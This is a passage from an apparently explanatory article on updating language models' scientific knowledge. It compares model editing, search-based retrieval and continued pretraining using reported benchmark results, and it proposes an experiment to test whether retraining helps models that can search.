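Editing also suits single values, such as a critical temperature, better than findings with conditions attached. Correcting a finding like "the drug helps only patients with a certain mutation" may affect many related statements. Wang and colleagues rate editing as unsuitable for adding knowledge of a whole field. *ScienceMeter* did not include editing, so there is no direct comparison with the other two methods on the same scientific claims. Editing is probably best for making a short list of important corrections to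 an open model that has to work without a search tool.

### Whether search makes old weights a minor problem

The developers of Librarian argue that it is better to keep access to the literature outside the model than to build it into ever-larger models. Any model can then use the same source, and improvements to the source benefit all of them. If they are right, an old knowledge cutoff matters little as long as the model can search.

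Sun and Peng's results offer some of the best support for this view. Answering from memory, their four models scored between 0.548 and 0.805, but with the full agent, all four scored between 0.828 and 0.853. Thorough searching almost eliminated the effect of differences in stored knowledge. However, all four models were strong, and the task was narrow and well defined.

The opposing view is that a model needs current knowledge to search well and judge what it finds. A researcher who has followed a field knows its new terms, which groups disagree and which results would be surprising. A model with old weights may not search for a method that appeared after its cutoff, or may reject a correct new paper because it contradicts the training data. The missed neutron study shows that searching for a material's name is not always enough.

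The results from Hu and colleagues seem to support this reply, since models with more stored knowledge also tended to gain more from search. With search, GPT-5.4's score rose from 48.6% to 70.1%, while that of Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, rose from 15.3% to 17.4%. But stronger models also reason better, and one exception suggests that reasoning matters more. Qwen3.8 27B had about as little stored knowledge as Gemma, scoring 16.7% without search, but reached 40.3% with it.

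Retraining has advantages over supplying papers at question time. It can improve a model's command of a language or a field's vocabulary, which supplying a few documents does not. It also lets a model draw on thousands of papers at once, including ones a user might not think to look for, and answer questions when no search tool is available. In *ScienceMeter*'s judgement task, the smaller model also learned more new claims from the best training method than from being given the abstract.

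Retraining can also be combined with supplying papers at question time, but there is little evidence that this helps. *ScienceMeter* found that training the larger model brought no overall improvement when the abstract was also supplied. This is not surprising, because the supplied abstract already contained the answer.

A better test would start with two copies of an open model and continue pretraining one on papers from a recent year, with older text mixed in to limit forgetting. Both copies would then use the same search tool to answer questions about findings from that year and the months after it. If the updated copy found better papers or handled contradictions better, retraining would be worth its cost even for a model that can search.
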